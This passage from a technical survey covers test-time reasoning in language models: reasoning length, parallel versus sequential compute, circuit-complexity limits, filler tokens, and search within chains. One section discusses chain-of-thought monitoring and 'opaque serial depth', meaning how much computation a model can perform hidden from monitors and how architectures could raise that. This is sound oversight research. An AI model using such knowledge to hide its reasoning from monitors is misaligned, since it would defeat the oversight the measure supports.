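The decline might also come partly from the accumulated text. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) proposes stabilizing forced chains by having the network keep only a changing subset of its earlier thoughts.

### Questions of fact

Extra reasoning does little for questions that depend on remembering a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models without access to outside information. Depending on the model, the study varied the length of reasoning with an effort setting, a token budget or budget forcing. Accuracy for o4-mini stayed almost the same on all three benchmarks when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens.

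The first bit of reasoning can still help a lot. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 20.1% with minimal effort and 41.4% with low effort. On FRAMES, where a question may ask which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Part of the gain on FRAMES came from GPT-5 attempting more questions, since it had declined to answer 75% of them at minimal effort. Medium effort added only 3–5 points on FRAMES, and high effort added nothing further. Gemini 2.5's accuracy kept rising for longer as its reasoning budget grew, but mainly because the smallest budgets cut off its reasoning, as in Wu's experiments.

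Some models guessed more often when they reasoned for longer, a change that accuracy alone would not reveal. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer.

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat curves with information theory. Neither a longer chain nor more samples can add information about the correct answer that the trained model doesn't already contain. If a question has $m$ equally likely answers and the model holds $I$ bits of information about which is correct, then

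$$P(\text{wrong})\ge 1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 m}$$

If there are 1,024 possible answers and the model has 2 bits of information about which is correct, it must be wrong at least 70% of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is weak when the question contains everything needed to work out the answer, as in most mathematics problems.

A search tool lifts the limit by supplying new information. On a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search a collection of documents. Without the tool, accuracy didn't change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens. But having tools doesn't guarantee a gain from more reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite a study of agents in which higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark.

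### Parallel and sequential methods at matched compute

Published comparisons conflict on whether one long line of reasoning is better than many short ones when the total number of tokens is fixed.

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on two years of AIME and on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. In the parallel condition, a model answered three, six or nine times independently, and a vote decided the final answer. In the sequential condition, it answered once and then revised its work in further rounds, with all its earlier reasoning in context. Each attempt or round could use up to 4,096 tokens. The sequential condition did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. In a separate test with Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond, it scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

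Ghosal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with 16,000 tokens per problem. On GSM8K, forcing their smallest model to keep thinking lowered its accuracy by 11.8 points, while taking a vote among many chains of normal length raised it by 10.1 points.

| Study | Sequential method | Parallel method | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | s1 after training, with "Wait" added up to six times | Vote among up to 64 answers from the model before training | Sequential |
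| Sharma and Chopra | Three to nine rounds, then a vote over the rounds | Vote among three to nine answers | Sequential in 43 of 45 cases |
| Ghosal and colleagues | One chain with "Wait" added repeatedly | Vote among many chains | Parallel |

Differences between the sequential methods in these studies explain much of the disagreement. Ghosal and colleagues extended chains far past the point where the model would have stopped and used only the final answer, so a late mistake could replace a correct answer that the model had already reached. Sharma and Chopra told the model to look for errors in each round and chose the final answer by a vote across all rounds, so one bad revision did less harm. That vote is an external selector, so the advantage of their sequential method doesn't come entirely from the longer chain.

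Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1 with votes among answers from the original Qwen model, which has different weights. The votes never matched s1's accuracy, which the researchers took as support for sequential scaling. But s1 scored 50% on AIME 2024 even without being forced to continue reasoning, while the original model scored 26.7%, so most of the difference came from training. A fair test would compare a longer s1 chain with a vote among several s1 chains.

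The limit of 4,096 tokens may also have favored the sequential condition in Sharma and Chopra's experiments. For comparison, s1's longest AIME chains averaged 7,320 tokens. A parallel attempt that reaches the limit loses its unfinished work, but a sequential round can continue from where the last one stopped. This would help to explain the largest gap, on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with sequential reasoning and 30.0% with parallel. The sequential advantage for Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond shrank from 7.6 points with three rounds or attempts to 2.1 points, or about four questions, with six and with nine.

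Some of their figures also conflict. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six rounds, the score is 66.7% in the main results but at most 56.7%, the same as the parallel score, in a comparison of voting rules. The broad pattern doesn't depend on this case, but the conflict is a reason for some caution about the margins.

How the parallel method selects its answer can also change which method does better. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and revision raises its accuracy to 50%. A vote among many samples would almost always choose the wrong answer, so revision would do much better. With a perfect checker, ten samples would succeed 89% of the time, so parallel sampling would do better. *Large Language Monkeys* measured coverage, while the studies above used votes, so their parallel results aren't comparable.

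*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that parallel sampling eventually stalls because the remaining problems are ones the model rarely solves, so further progress requires spending more computation on each answer. This is a reason to expect sequential methods to do relatively better on problems near the limit of a model's ability, provided the model can make use of the extra length. On factual questions, neither approach helps much. Zhao and colleagues found that voting among up to 15 answers also mostly left accuracy flat, although it reduced wrong answers because the models declined to answer more often.

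Equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal computation or time. When a model generates a token, its attention mechanism compares that token with all the earlier ones. A chain of 16,000 tokens requires about 128 million such comparisons, while 16 chains of 1,000 tokens require about 8 million. Attention is only part of the total computation, but its share grows with length. The long chain also takes more time, because the model has to generate its tokens one after another, while separate chains can run simultaneously. However, a parallel method that uses a model to judge the chains needs extra computation to do so, and Yang and colleagues found that studies differ on whether they count it.

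### What a clean gain establishes

A good experiment keeps the weights and questions fixed, sets the length of the reasoning chain, and compares the model's performance with its performance when it stops by itself. It also has to rule out an effect of the prompt, because an instruction to review one's work might improve even a fresh attempt. A good control would give the model the same instruction without its earlier reasoning.

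If a gain survives these checks, later computation must have used earlier text, whether by finishing it, correcting it or choosing among the answers in it. Suppose a model instead ignored its earlier attempts, started again after each "Wait", and reported its last attempt. If it is right 60% of the time on a fresh attempt, its accuracy would stay at 60% however many attempts it wrote.

A clear drop in accuracy with longer reasoning can also be evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning text. When Claude Opus 4 went from the right number of fruits to a wrong one as it reasoned, what it had written about the distractors probably influenced its answer.

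But a model can use earlier text without searching. To add two long numbers, it can work from right to left and write down each digit and carry. The sum will probably be wrong if a program stops the model halfway and right if the model finishes. Each column depends on the carry from the one before, but the model never has to consider an alternative.

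## Serial computation that is not search

In long addition, as in many other tasks, each step needs the result of the previous one. A model can carry out only a limited number of such steps in one forward pass, but writing down intermediate results lets it continue from them in the next pass. This serial computation is the main alternative to search as an explanation for a gain from longer reasoning, and on some tasks it explains the whole gain.

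### Following a lookup table

Suppose a prompt contains a table that sends A to F, F to C, C to H, H to B, B to E, E to G, G to D and D to A, listed in scrambled order. The task is to start at A, apply the table five times and give the resulting letter. The chain of thought F, C, H, B, E gives the right answer, E. Each letter determines the next, so the model never has to choose between options.

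Now let the table have $m$ items, linked in a single loop in random order, and let the number of applications $n$ be smaller than $m$. A model that copies each entry correctly is always right. A model that has to answer without following the table can only guess among the other $m-1$ items, so it is right about once in $m$. The sequential gain is therefore about

$$G\approx 1-\frac{1}{m}$$

With 1,000 items, accuracy rises from 0.1% to 100%, a factor of 1,000. The factor grows without limit as the table gets larger, and the chain still generates no alternatives.

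A vote among short chains doesn't help, because the guesses don't favor the correct item. About 63% of the time, 1,000 guesses would include the correct item, but a checker would have to follow the table to recognize it, which would make the guesses unnecessary.

The accuracy curve for this task can also look like gradual progress. Suppose the tables are very large, the values of $n$ in a benchmark are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, and a program stops each chain after a set number of lookups. The model then solves about 25% of the questions with 10 lookups, 50% with 100 and 75% with 1,000, which is a straight line when the number of lookups is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Some readers took a similarly smooth curve for OpenAI's o1 as a sign of search.

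Instead of following the entries one by one, one can use the original table to build a second table of two-step jumps, then a third of four-step jumps, and so on, filling in all the entries of each new table at the same time. This takes about ten rounds for $n=1{,}000$ instead of 1,000 steps. A network could in principle do this without writing out intermediate steps, using its layers for the rounds. But the number of layers is fixed, so a large enough $n$ would still require more rounds than they can perform.

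### What a forward pass can and cannot compute

A network can perform many operations at once within a layer, but an operation that needs the result of another usually has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers is the same however hard the problem is. When the model writes a token, though, the next forward pass starts again at the first layer and can use that token. Over a chain of 1,000 tokens, the model therefore goes through its layers 1,000 times, and each pass can use the tokens already written.

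Complexity theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the greatest number of gates that a signal can pass through in turn before it comes out. The class TC$^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates is at most some fixed power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The class TC$^k$ is the same except that the depth may grow as the $k$-th power of the logarithm of the input length.

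A transformer (the standard kind of language model) with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) summarizes how a chain of thought changes this. The model stays in TC0 if the chain's length is constant or grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the chain can have polynomial length, then for every polynomial-time algorithm there is a transformer that can carry it out.

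They also compare written chains with models that feed their hidden states back into the network without turning them into text. A written chain can work through a circuit one gate at a time, so the number of steps it needs grows with the circuit's size. A looped model can process all the gates at the same depth together, so the number of rounds it needs grows only with the circuit's depth. A written chain may therefore be long because the circuit has many gates at the same depth, even if few of the chain's steps depend on one another.

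These results describe what some setting of the weights could do as inputs grow without limit. They don't establish how many lookups a particular 60-layer model can do in one pass, or whether training will find weights that follow the table correctly.

### One long chain against many short ones

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, applied this theory to the choice between sequential and parallel computation. Their task uses a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). The model receives the edges in random order and three vertices, $s$, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and has to say whether $t_1$ or $t_2$ is connected to $s$. Exactly one of them is, so random guessing is right half the time.

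Their main theorem concerns transformers of bounded depth and limited precision, on graphs with $n$ vertices:

- For some constant $c$, a transformer with one chain of at most $n^c$ tokens solves every instance.
- For any constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, a majority vote among at most $n^{C_1}$ independent chains, each with at most $C_2$ tokens, has an accuracy of at most $\tfrac12+o(1)$. The term $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as the graph grows.

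The second part assumes that TC0 does not contain L, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size. Most complexity theorists believe this, but no one has proved it. Connectivity is one of the hardest problems in L, so constant-depth circuits that solved it could be adapted to solve every other problem in L.

Many short chains can't replace the long one because pooling them adds width but little depth. Each short chain corresponds to a shallow circuit. Putting polynomially many side by side gives a wider circuit of the same depth, and the vote adds only a majority gate at the end, so the whole pool is still in TC0. In the lookup table example, if 1,000 people can each do only one lookup and can't communicate, none of them can usefully take the 500th step, because none knows where the 499th ended.

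For the long chain, the proof uses breadth-first search, which visits the neighbors of $s$, then their neighbors, and so on until it reaches $t_1$ or $t_2$. On a graph with many branches, the algorithm generates candidate vertices and tests each one against a goal, so the chain contains a search. But if the graph consists of two separate paths, with $s$ at the end of one, each vertex leads to only one new vertex, and breadth-first search does the same thing as following a lookup table. The theorem covers both cases, so we can't infer from an advantage for the long chain which kind of computation produced it.

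The theorem leaves a large gap between chains of constant length and chains of polynomial length. To study chains in that gap, Mirtaheri and colleagues treated a chain as a series of queries, each revealing the neighbors of one vertex, and assumed that the chain's length limits the number of queries. They give heuristic reasons for this simplification but don't prove that it holds for transformers. For two paths of length 100, 99 queries are enough to be right every time, but any method limited to 49 is right exactly half the time, and voting over more samples doesn't improve on that.

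Their second family, called bridge graphs, forces the model to choose between routes. At each of $d$ stages, a short path of length $l$ and a long path of length $2l$ lead to the next intersection. The model starts at $s$ and can only query vertices that earlier queries have revealed. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some method that makes $(1+\delta)2ld$ queries succeeds with probability at least

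$$1-\exp\left(-\tfrac12 d\delta^2\right)$$

while no method that makes at most $(1-\delta)\tfrac32 ld$ queries can succeed with a probability above

$$\tfrac12+\exp\left(-\tfrac34 d\delta^2\right)$$

With $d=100$, $l=10$ and $\delta=0.3$, accuracy is at least 98.9% with 2,600 queries and at most 50.1% with 1,050, even though the shortest route has only 1,000 steps. If all graphs are equally hard, it would take about 34,000 of the shorter runs for a vote to be right two thirds of the time, which is still less accurate than a single chain about two and a half times as long.

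Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this on bridge graphs with small transformers trained from scratch. Some models learned to write only the shortest path, and others learned to write a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another. The models that wrote only the shortest path did barely better than guessing. They had to pick the right branch at each fork before exploring any of them in writing, so these small models evidently couldn't explore the branches without writing them out.

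With the best training strategy, offsetting a small cut in chain length took many more samples, even when a checker picked the best answer. Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar range of lengths with majority voting and a distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, which they had not trained for the task. On the two-path graphs, voting was also ineffective for reasoning models below a minimum chain length. Mirtaheri and colleagues chose tasks that need many dependent steps, so their results don't settle the conflicting matched-compute comparisons on mathematics and science questions.

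### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to machine learning in general in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modeling physical systems, requires more serial computation, and that more parallel computation isn't enough.

They call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. They call all other problems inherently serial. Being inherently serial is a much stricter standard than being too deep for one forward pass. The iterated lookup is parallel under this definition, because doubling the jumps takes only about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Graph connectivity is parallel too. Yet if the assumption about TC0 and L holds, a fixed-depth transformer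 can't solve either in general without a long chain. A sequential gain therefore doesn't show that a task is inherently serial.

Rule 110, a cellular automaton made of a row of cells that are each on or off, is a clearer example of an inherently serial problem. Eight fixed rules determine a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. No known general method finds the state of a cell in row 1,000 without computing most of the dependent steps in between. A model could write out each row in turn and get the right answer without considering any alternative. Liu and colleagues also list the motion of colliding particles, which needs no choices either, and sequential decision problems and mathematical questions, where search might help. Their hypothesis predicts a sequential gain in all four cases.

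They state several limits themselves:

- Seriality concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may solve most of the instances that occur in practice.
- A parallel method may also give an approximate answer that is good enough.
- For problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation, not its serial order.

The hypothesis also depends on the unproven belief that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial.

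The third limit affects their opening example, a hard Sudoku in which every blank depends on the others. Sudoku generalized to boards of any size is NP-complete, so it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Solving such puzzles may involve a lot of trial and error as well as long deductions. A longer chain could help with either, so the gain alone wouldn't show which the model was doing.

### How much can happen between readable tokens

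If a task needs more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to write down intermediate results. Researchers who monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehavior rely on this, because it limits how much reasoning can stay hidden. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit as a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can perform without passing through an intermediate result that people can interpret, such as a written token.

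They calculate an upper bound as follows:

1. Draw the model's whole computation as a circuit in which each gate takes at most two numbers.
2. Mark the points that count as interpretable. For an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens.
3. Find the longest path between marked points that doesn't pass through another one.

Summing 1,024 numbers takes ten levels of such gates, because the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Much of this depth comes from the long sums inside each layer, so the bounds are not counts of reasoning steps. They are also only upper bounds, because finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is generally intractable.

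Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a more specific version of the measure. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, specify what counts as an interpretable point. It must output text or other human-readable data of a kind that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Later training must not expand this set of outputs with new kinds of symbols, or turn the tokens into a code for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

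$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width of the hidden states, $S$ is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For example, a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 has a depth of about 5,160 on a text of 131,072 tokens.

Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure, mainly because Sheffield and colleagues' method lets each gate do more. Figures from the two methods are therefore not comparable. No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 on Sheffield and colleagues' measure, and they estimate that continued scaling would add about 22% a year.

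Changes to the architecture could add much more. Coconut, a method from Meta, feeds the network's final hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token. With 1,000 such steps, the opaque depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra's depth may be two or three times that of OpenAI's earlier models.

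The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, starts with random tokens and revises a whole block of text over up to 48 steps, passing hidden vectors from each step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates a depth of 608,016 if those vectors are opaque, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can interpret the vectors, the ratio falls to 1.1. Engels and colleagues could reduce each vector to a mixture of its eight most probable tokens without hurting performance, which favors the lower figure, but many of those tokens were hard to interpret. A stricter cutoff that kept only tokens with a probability above 3% also preserved performance, and the remaining tokens were mostly guesses at the final text.

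A low opaque depth makes a long hidden search less likely. If a search must evaluate each of thousands of candidates before choosing the next, the model will probably have to write some of it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning as an example. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve the general problem of choosing the best actions in a changing environment, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

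A low depth doesn't rule out a wide, shallow search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the measure allows "vast parallel reasoning". In four-number Countdown, for example, each of the 1,152 paths takes three operations. A circuit could compute all the paths at once, compare every result with the target, and combine the outcomes in pairs to find one that works. With Sheffield and colleagues' gates, this takes about 15 levels: three for the operations, one for the comparison and eleven for the combining. Even the smallest Gemma 3 model has over a hundred times that depth, though this doesn't show that any language model has learned such a circuit.

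High depth is not evidence of search either. Most of the computed depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, comes from a small calculation that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their measure, since the calculation is far too simple to contain any hidden reasoning. An iterated lookup in hidden states could also be very deep without comparing anything.

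### Filler tokens

Researchers use filler tokens to separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of written content. They put a meaningless sequence, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The network processes every dot, so it performs more operations before it answers, but the dots contain no intermediate results.

The dots add width and almost no depth. Each layer at a given dot can use what the previous layer computed at earlier dots, but information can't travel from a late layer back to an early one, so the longest chain of dependent operations barely grows. In the formula for the largest Gemma 3 model, doubling the number of tokens adds 20 to a depth of more than 11,000. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) draws the same distinction between "pause" tokens, which increase a model's width, and looping, which increases its depth. Even if the model generates the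 dots itself, they pass on no results if it would have written the same dots for any question.

Theoretical results support this. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If the network also repeats its layers $O(\log^d n)$ times on inputs of length $n$, it can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the first result holds under many changes of architecture, but that models whose numerical precision doesn't grow with the input are limited to a smaller class, AC0. So if TC0 does not contain L, no polynomial number of filler tokens can replace the written steps on long lookups.

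In early tests, the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did as well without filler tokens as with them on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can benefit from filler. They trained a small model, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on the 3SUM problem. The input is a list of short digit sequences, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. With filler tokens, the model reached 100% accuracy on problems that it couldn't solve when it answered immediately.

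The dots could help because the checks don't depend on one another. With 12 inputs there are 66 pairs. Each dot can add up one pair in one layer, and the next layer can check whether a third input completes the sum. The final token then outputs whether any dot has a match. This is much closer to search than the lookup table is, since the network would be testing many candidates against a criterion in parallel, without writing any of them down.

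The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that broke the problem into these independent checks. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use the dots. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports more success with training on fixed blocks of filler tokens.

Some recent large models benefit from filler without any such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model had to calculate a value such as $3y-79$ from $x=51$ and $y=2x-21$. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. On a task that required adding two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy only from 21% to 24%.

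Filler improved results on the equations even though each value depends on the one before and filler doesn't add depth. The problem has only a few steps, which can fit into one pass through about 60 layers. Brauer and colleagues converted the activations in each layer into token probabilities and found traces of the intermediate values. Without filler, these values appeared in order from earlier to later layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They conclude that the computation over filler looked more like an ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like a written derivation, though they note that this is a visual comparison on one task.

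To check that the model used what was stored at the dots, they took pairs of addition questions that differed only in a remembered fact and copied the activations at the dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer.

Other results are less favorable. *Think Fast* (2026) tested frontier models without a written chain on a range of benchmarks and found almost no overall effect from filler, although repeating the question helped some models moderately. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler improved Qwen3-235B's performance on a variable-counting task, but none did on arithmetic. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits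 lowered it from about 90% to nearly zero. The drop suggests that some fillers change which task the model performs, which could also affect the cases in which accuracy rises. No filler matched an ordinary written chain.

Filler is therefore a useful control for a sequential gain. If accuracy stays high when an experimenter replaces the chain with the same number of dots, the written content wasn't necessary. If the gain disappears, the model probably needed the content, though a badly chosen filler can lower accuracy by itself. Neither result shows whether the model searched. The lookup table needs written steps but no comparison, while the dots in 3SUM could support a search without written steps. The values that Brauer and colleagues recovered at the dots were mostly retrieved facts and partial results of a single calculation, with no sign of competing answers. However, their method can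 detect only content that resembles tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it could have missed competing answers.

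## Whether a long chain searches or only retries

A chain that correctly follows a lookup table isn't searching, because the table leaves nothing to choose. On tasks that offer alternatives, a long chain can make one attempt after another, and its gain depends on how it uses the failed ones. A chain that retries starts again without using its earlier failures, so it may repeat them. A chain that enumerates makes an attempt it hasn't made yet. A chain that prunes uses one failure to rule out other attempts that would also fail.

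### Retrying as the baseline

Suppose each attempt in a chain is correct with probability $p$, whatever the chain already contains. The model checks every attempt itself, with true and false acceptance rates $\tau$ and $f$. As before, $a=\tau p$ is the chance of a correct, accepted attempt and $s=\tau p+f(1-p)$ the chance of any acceptance. The chain stops at the first attempt it accepts, or gives up after $N$. To finish correctly at attempt $j$, it has to reject the first $j-1$ attempts and then accept a correct one, so its chance of success is

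$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}(1-s)^{j-1}a=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

This is exactly the success formula for $N$ parallel samples with the same check as the verifier. The derivation is original, not a published result. A chain that only retries therefore has the same accuracy curve and precision ceiling as parallel sampling with that check, so parallel sampling with the model's own check is the right baseline for a long chain. If the parallel samples are instead judged by a vote or an answer key, the comparison is harder to interpret, because the two methods differ in how they judge answers as well as how they produce them.

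The table compares the three kinds of chain, again using four-number Countdown as the example. It assumes that only one of the 1,152 paths is right, that the model is equally likely to take any of them, and that its check is perfect. The pruning chain is idealized in that it learns from each failure which move was the first mistake and never repeats it.

| Attempts | Retrying | Enumerating | Pruning |
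|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 14.2% |
| 38 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 100% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 576 | 39.4% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 1,152 | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Average number needed | 1,152 | 576.5 | 19.5 |

Enumeration hardly helps at first, because a chain that has tried few of the paths rarely repeats one. Even in the long run, it only halves the average number of tries when there is one right path, and reduces it by a third when there are two. Larger reductions require pruning or reusing partial results. Rejecting one wrong first move rules out 48 paths at once, which is why the last column differs so much from the others.

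These limits on enumeration depend on the paths being equally likely. Avoiding repeats can help a great deal when one wrong answer is much more likely than the others. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time and the right one 1% of the time, retrying takes 100 attempts on average, while a chain that never repeats an answer needs at most two.

In principle, retrying, enumerating and pruning chains differ in how likely an attempt is to succeed after all earlier ones have failed. For a retrying chain on the Countdown puzzle, this probability stays at 1 in 1,152. For an enumerating chain, it rises to 1 in 576 after 576 failures, and for a pruning chain it rises much faster. Researchers would have to measure it separately for each puzzle. In an average over many puzzles, the easy ones are solved first, leaving the harder ones, so the success rate can fall even if the chain is learning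 from its failures.

Retrying is still a weak form of internal search, as long as the model's own check decides when the chain stops. But failed attempts within the chain are no more useful than failed independent samples.

### When failures help

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out when a chain that keeps its failed attempts in context needs fewer attempts than parallel sampling. They assume that a solution has at most $n$ steps, with at most $W$ options at each. After a failed attempt, the language model reflects and marks one step as invalid, which makes it less likely to take that step again.

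The benefit of reflection depends on which step it marks as wrong. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and at each step the model picks between two options with equal probability. Independent attempts succeed about once in a million. If every reflection finds the earliest mistake, each failure permanently eliminates one wrong step, so 21 attempts are always enough. If reflections find only mistakes in the second half, they rule out a few endings but no bad beginnings. Wolf and colleagues prove that in this case the chance of getting the first step right doesn't change during the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts, where $n$ is the number of steps, or about 1,000 attempts here.

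Reflections don't have to be perfect. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model finds a solution within

$$T=\widetilde O\left(nWm_r+\frac{nW}{p_r\eta}\log\frac1\gamma+\frac{1}{p_r^2}\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

attempts. Here $p_r$ is the chance that a reflection finds the earliest mistake once the model has made it $m_r$ times, $\eta$ is how much each reflection lowers the score of the step it marks, and $\gamma$ is the smallest chance of continuing correctly from a correct beginning. The $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, whereas independent sampling can need exponentially many.

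The theorem assumes that the process stops as soon as it produces a correct solution, which amounts to a perfect final check, and that the model never continues from a beginning it has already rejected. It therefore shows what a chain could gain from good reflections, but whether real chains reflect this well has to be tested by experiment.

Wolf and colleagues cut reasoning models' chains on AIME 2025 at various points and measured how often the model succeeded when it continued from there. This pass rate generally rose along successful chains and stayed low and erratic along unsuccessful ones. Self-correction sometimes lowered it and sometimes raised it a lot. The researchers consider this more like shifting probability among solutions than steadily accumulating useful work.

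Retrying could also produce this pattern. A model that abandons a bad start returns to the chance of success it had at the beginning, so its pass rate jumps even if it uses nothing from the failed attempt. Stronger evidence of pruning would be a pass rate that rose above that starting level because the model used that attempt.

### Models trained to backtrack

Qin and colleagues compared a long chain with retrying on two games, using small models trained from scratch. For each game, they trained one model on complete records of a depth-first search, including dead ends, and another on only the correct solutions from those records. At test time, the backtracking model wrote a chain of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model wrote many separate solutions for a checker to test. They matched the two methods on the number of arithmetic operations, including the extra attention computation that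 a long chain requires.

The direct model with parallel sampling did better on Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku boards, in which only about 20 of the 81 cells were filled in at the start.

One cause of the poor Countdown result was the search in the training data. It used a rule of thumb to discard unpromising branches, sometimes discarded the right one, and solved only 57% of the puzzles. The backtracking model copied this search closely and made many mistakes on the same puzzles as the original search. The direct model usually needed fewer than ten attempts on the puzzles it solved, so backtracking could not have saved many attempts.

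The other cause was that the backtracking model had learned to write out every step. The model trained on records that left out one step solved 124 of the 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the model trained on every step, and did about as well as the direct model. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but not enough to overtake the direct model. Backtracking models with 3 million to 144 million parameters did about equally well on Countdown, probably because they were all near the limit set by their training data.

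Depth seems to explain much of the difference between the games. A Countdown path has three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. Qin and colleagues tested this by making Countdown deeper and Sudoku shallower. The deeper Countdown required reaching an intermediate target before the final one, and the direct model's advantage shrank or reversed. When Sudoku boards had ten more cells filled in, the backtracking model's advantage shrank at the larger of two model sizes, but the results at the smaller size were unclear. The theory of pruning would predict this pattern, since an early mistake rules out more in a deeper tree.

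Reinforcement learning changed the Countdown result. After further training on puzzles it had already seen, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, more than the search program that had produced its training data. It also no longer failed on the same puzzles as that program, so it was no longer just imitating the program. After the same kind of training, the direct model solved 82 of 200 puzzles on its first try. But it could already solve these puzzles within 64 samples, and its answers became so uniform that drawing more samples helped much less than before.

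These experiments show that a network can learn to search in its chain and can improve on the search it was taught. They show less about the value of long chains in general, because the two models had different training and a perfect checker picked from the parallel samples. When Qin and colleagues replaced the checker with a vote, the direct Countdown model did about as well as with a single sample, partly because a puzzle can have several correct solutions, which split the vote.

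### How often reflection changes an answer

General reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" without having been trained on records of a search program. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what follows such phrases in chains from eight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They used another language model to find every place where a chain stated a possible final answer to a mathematics problem, and treated the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection. People checked 426 of the answers it found and agreed with the other model on 94% of them.

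More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

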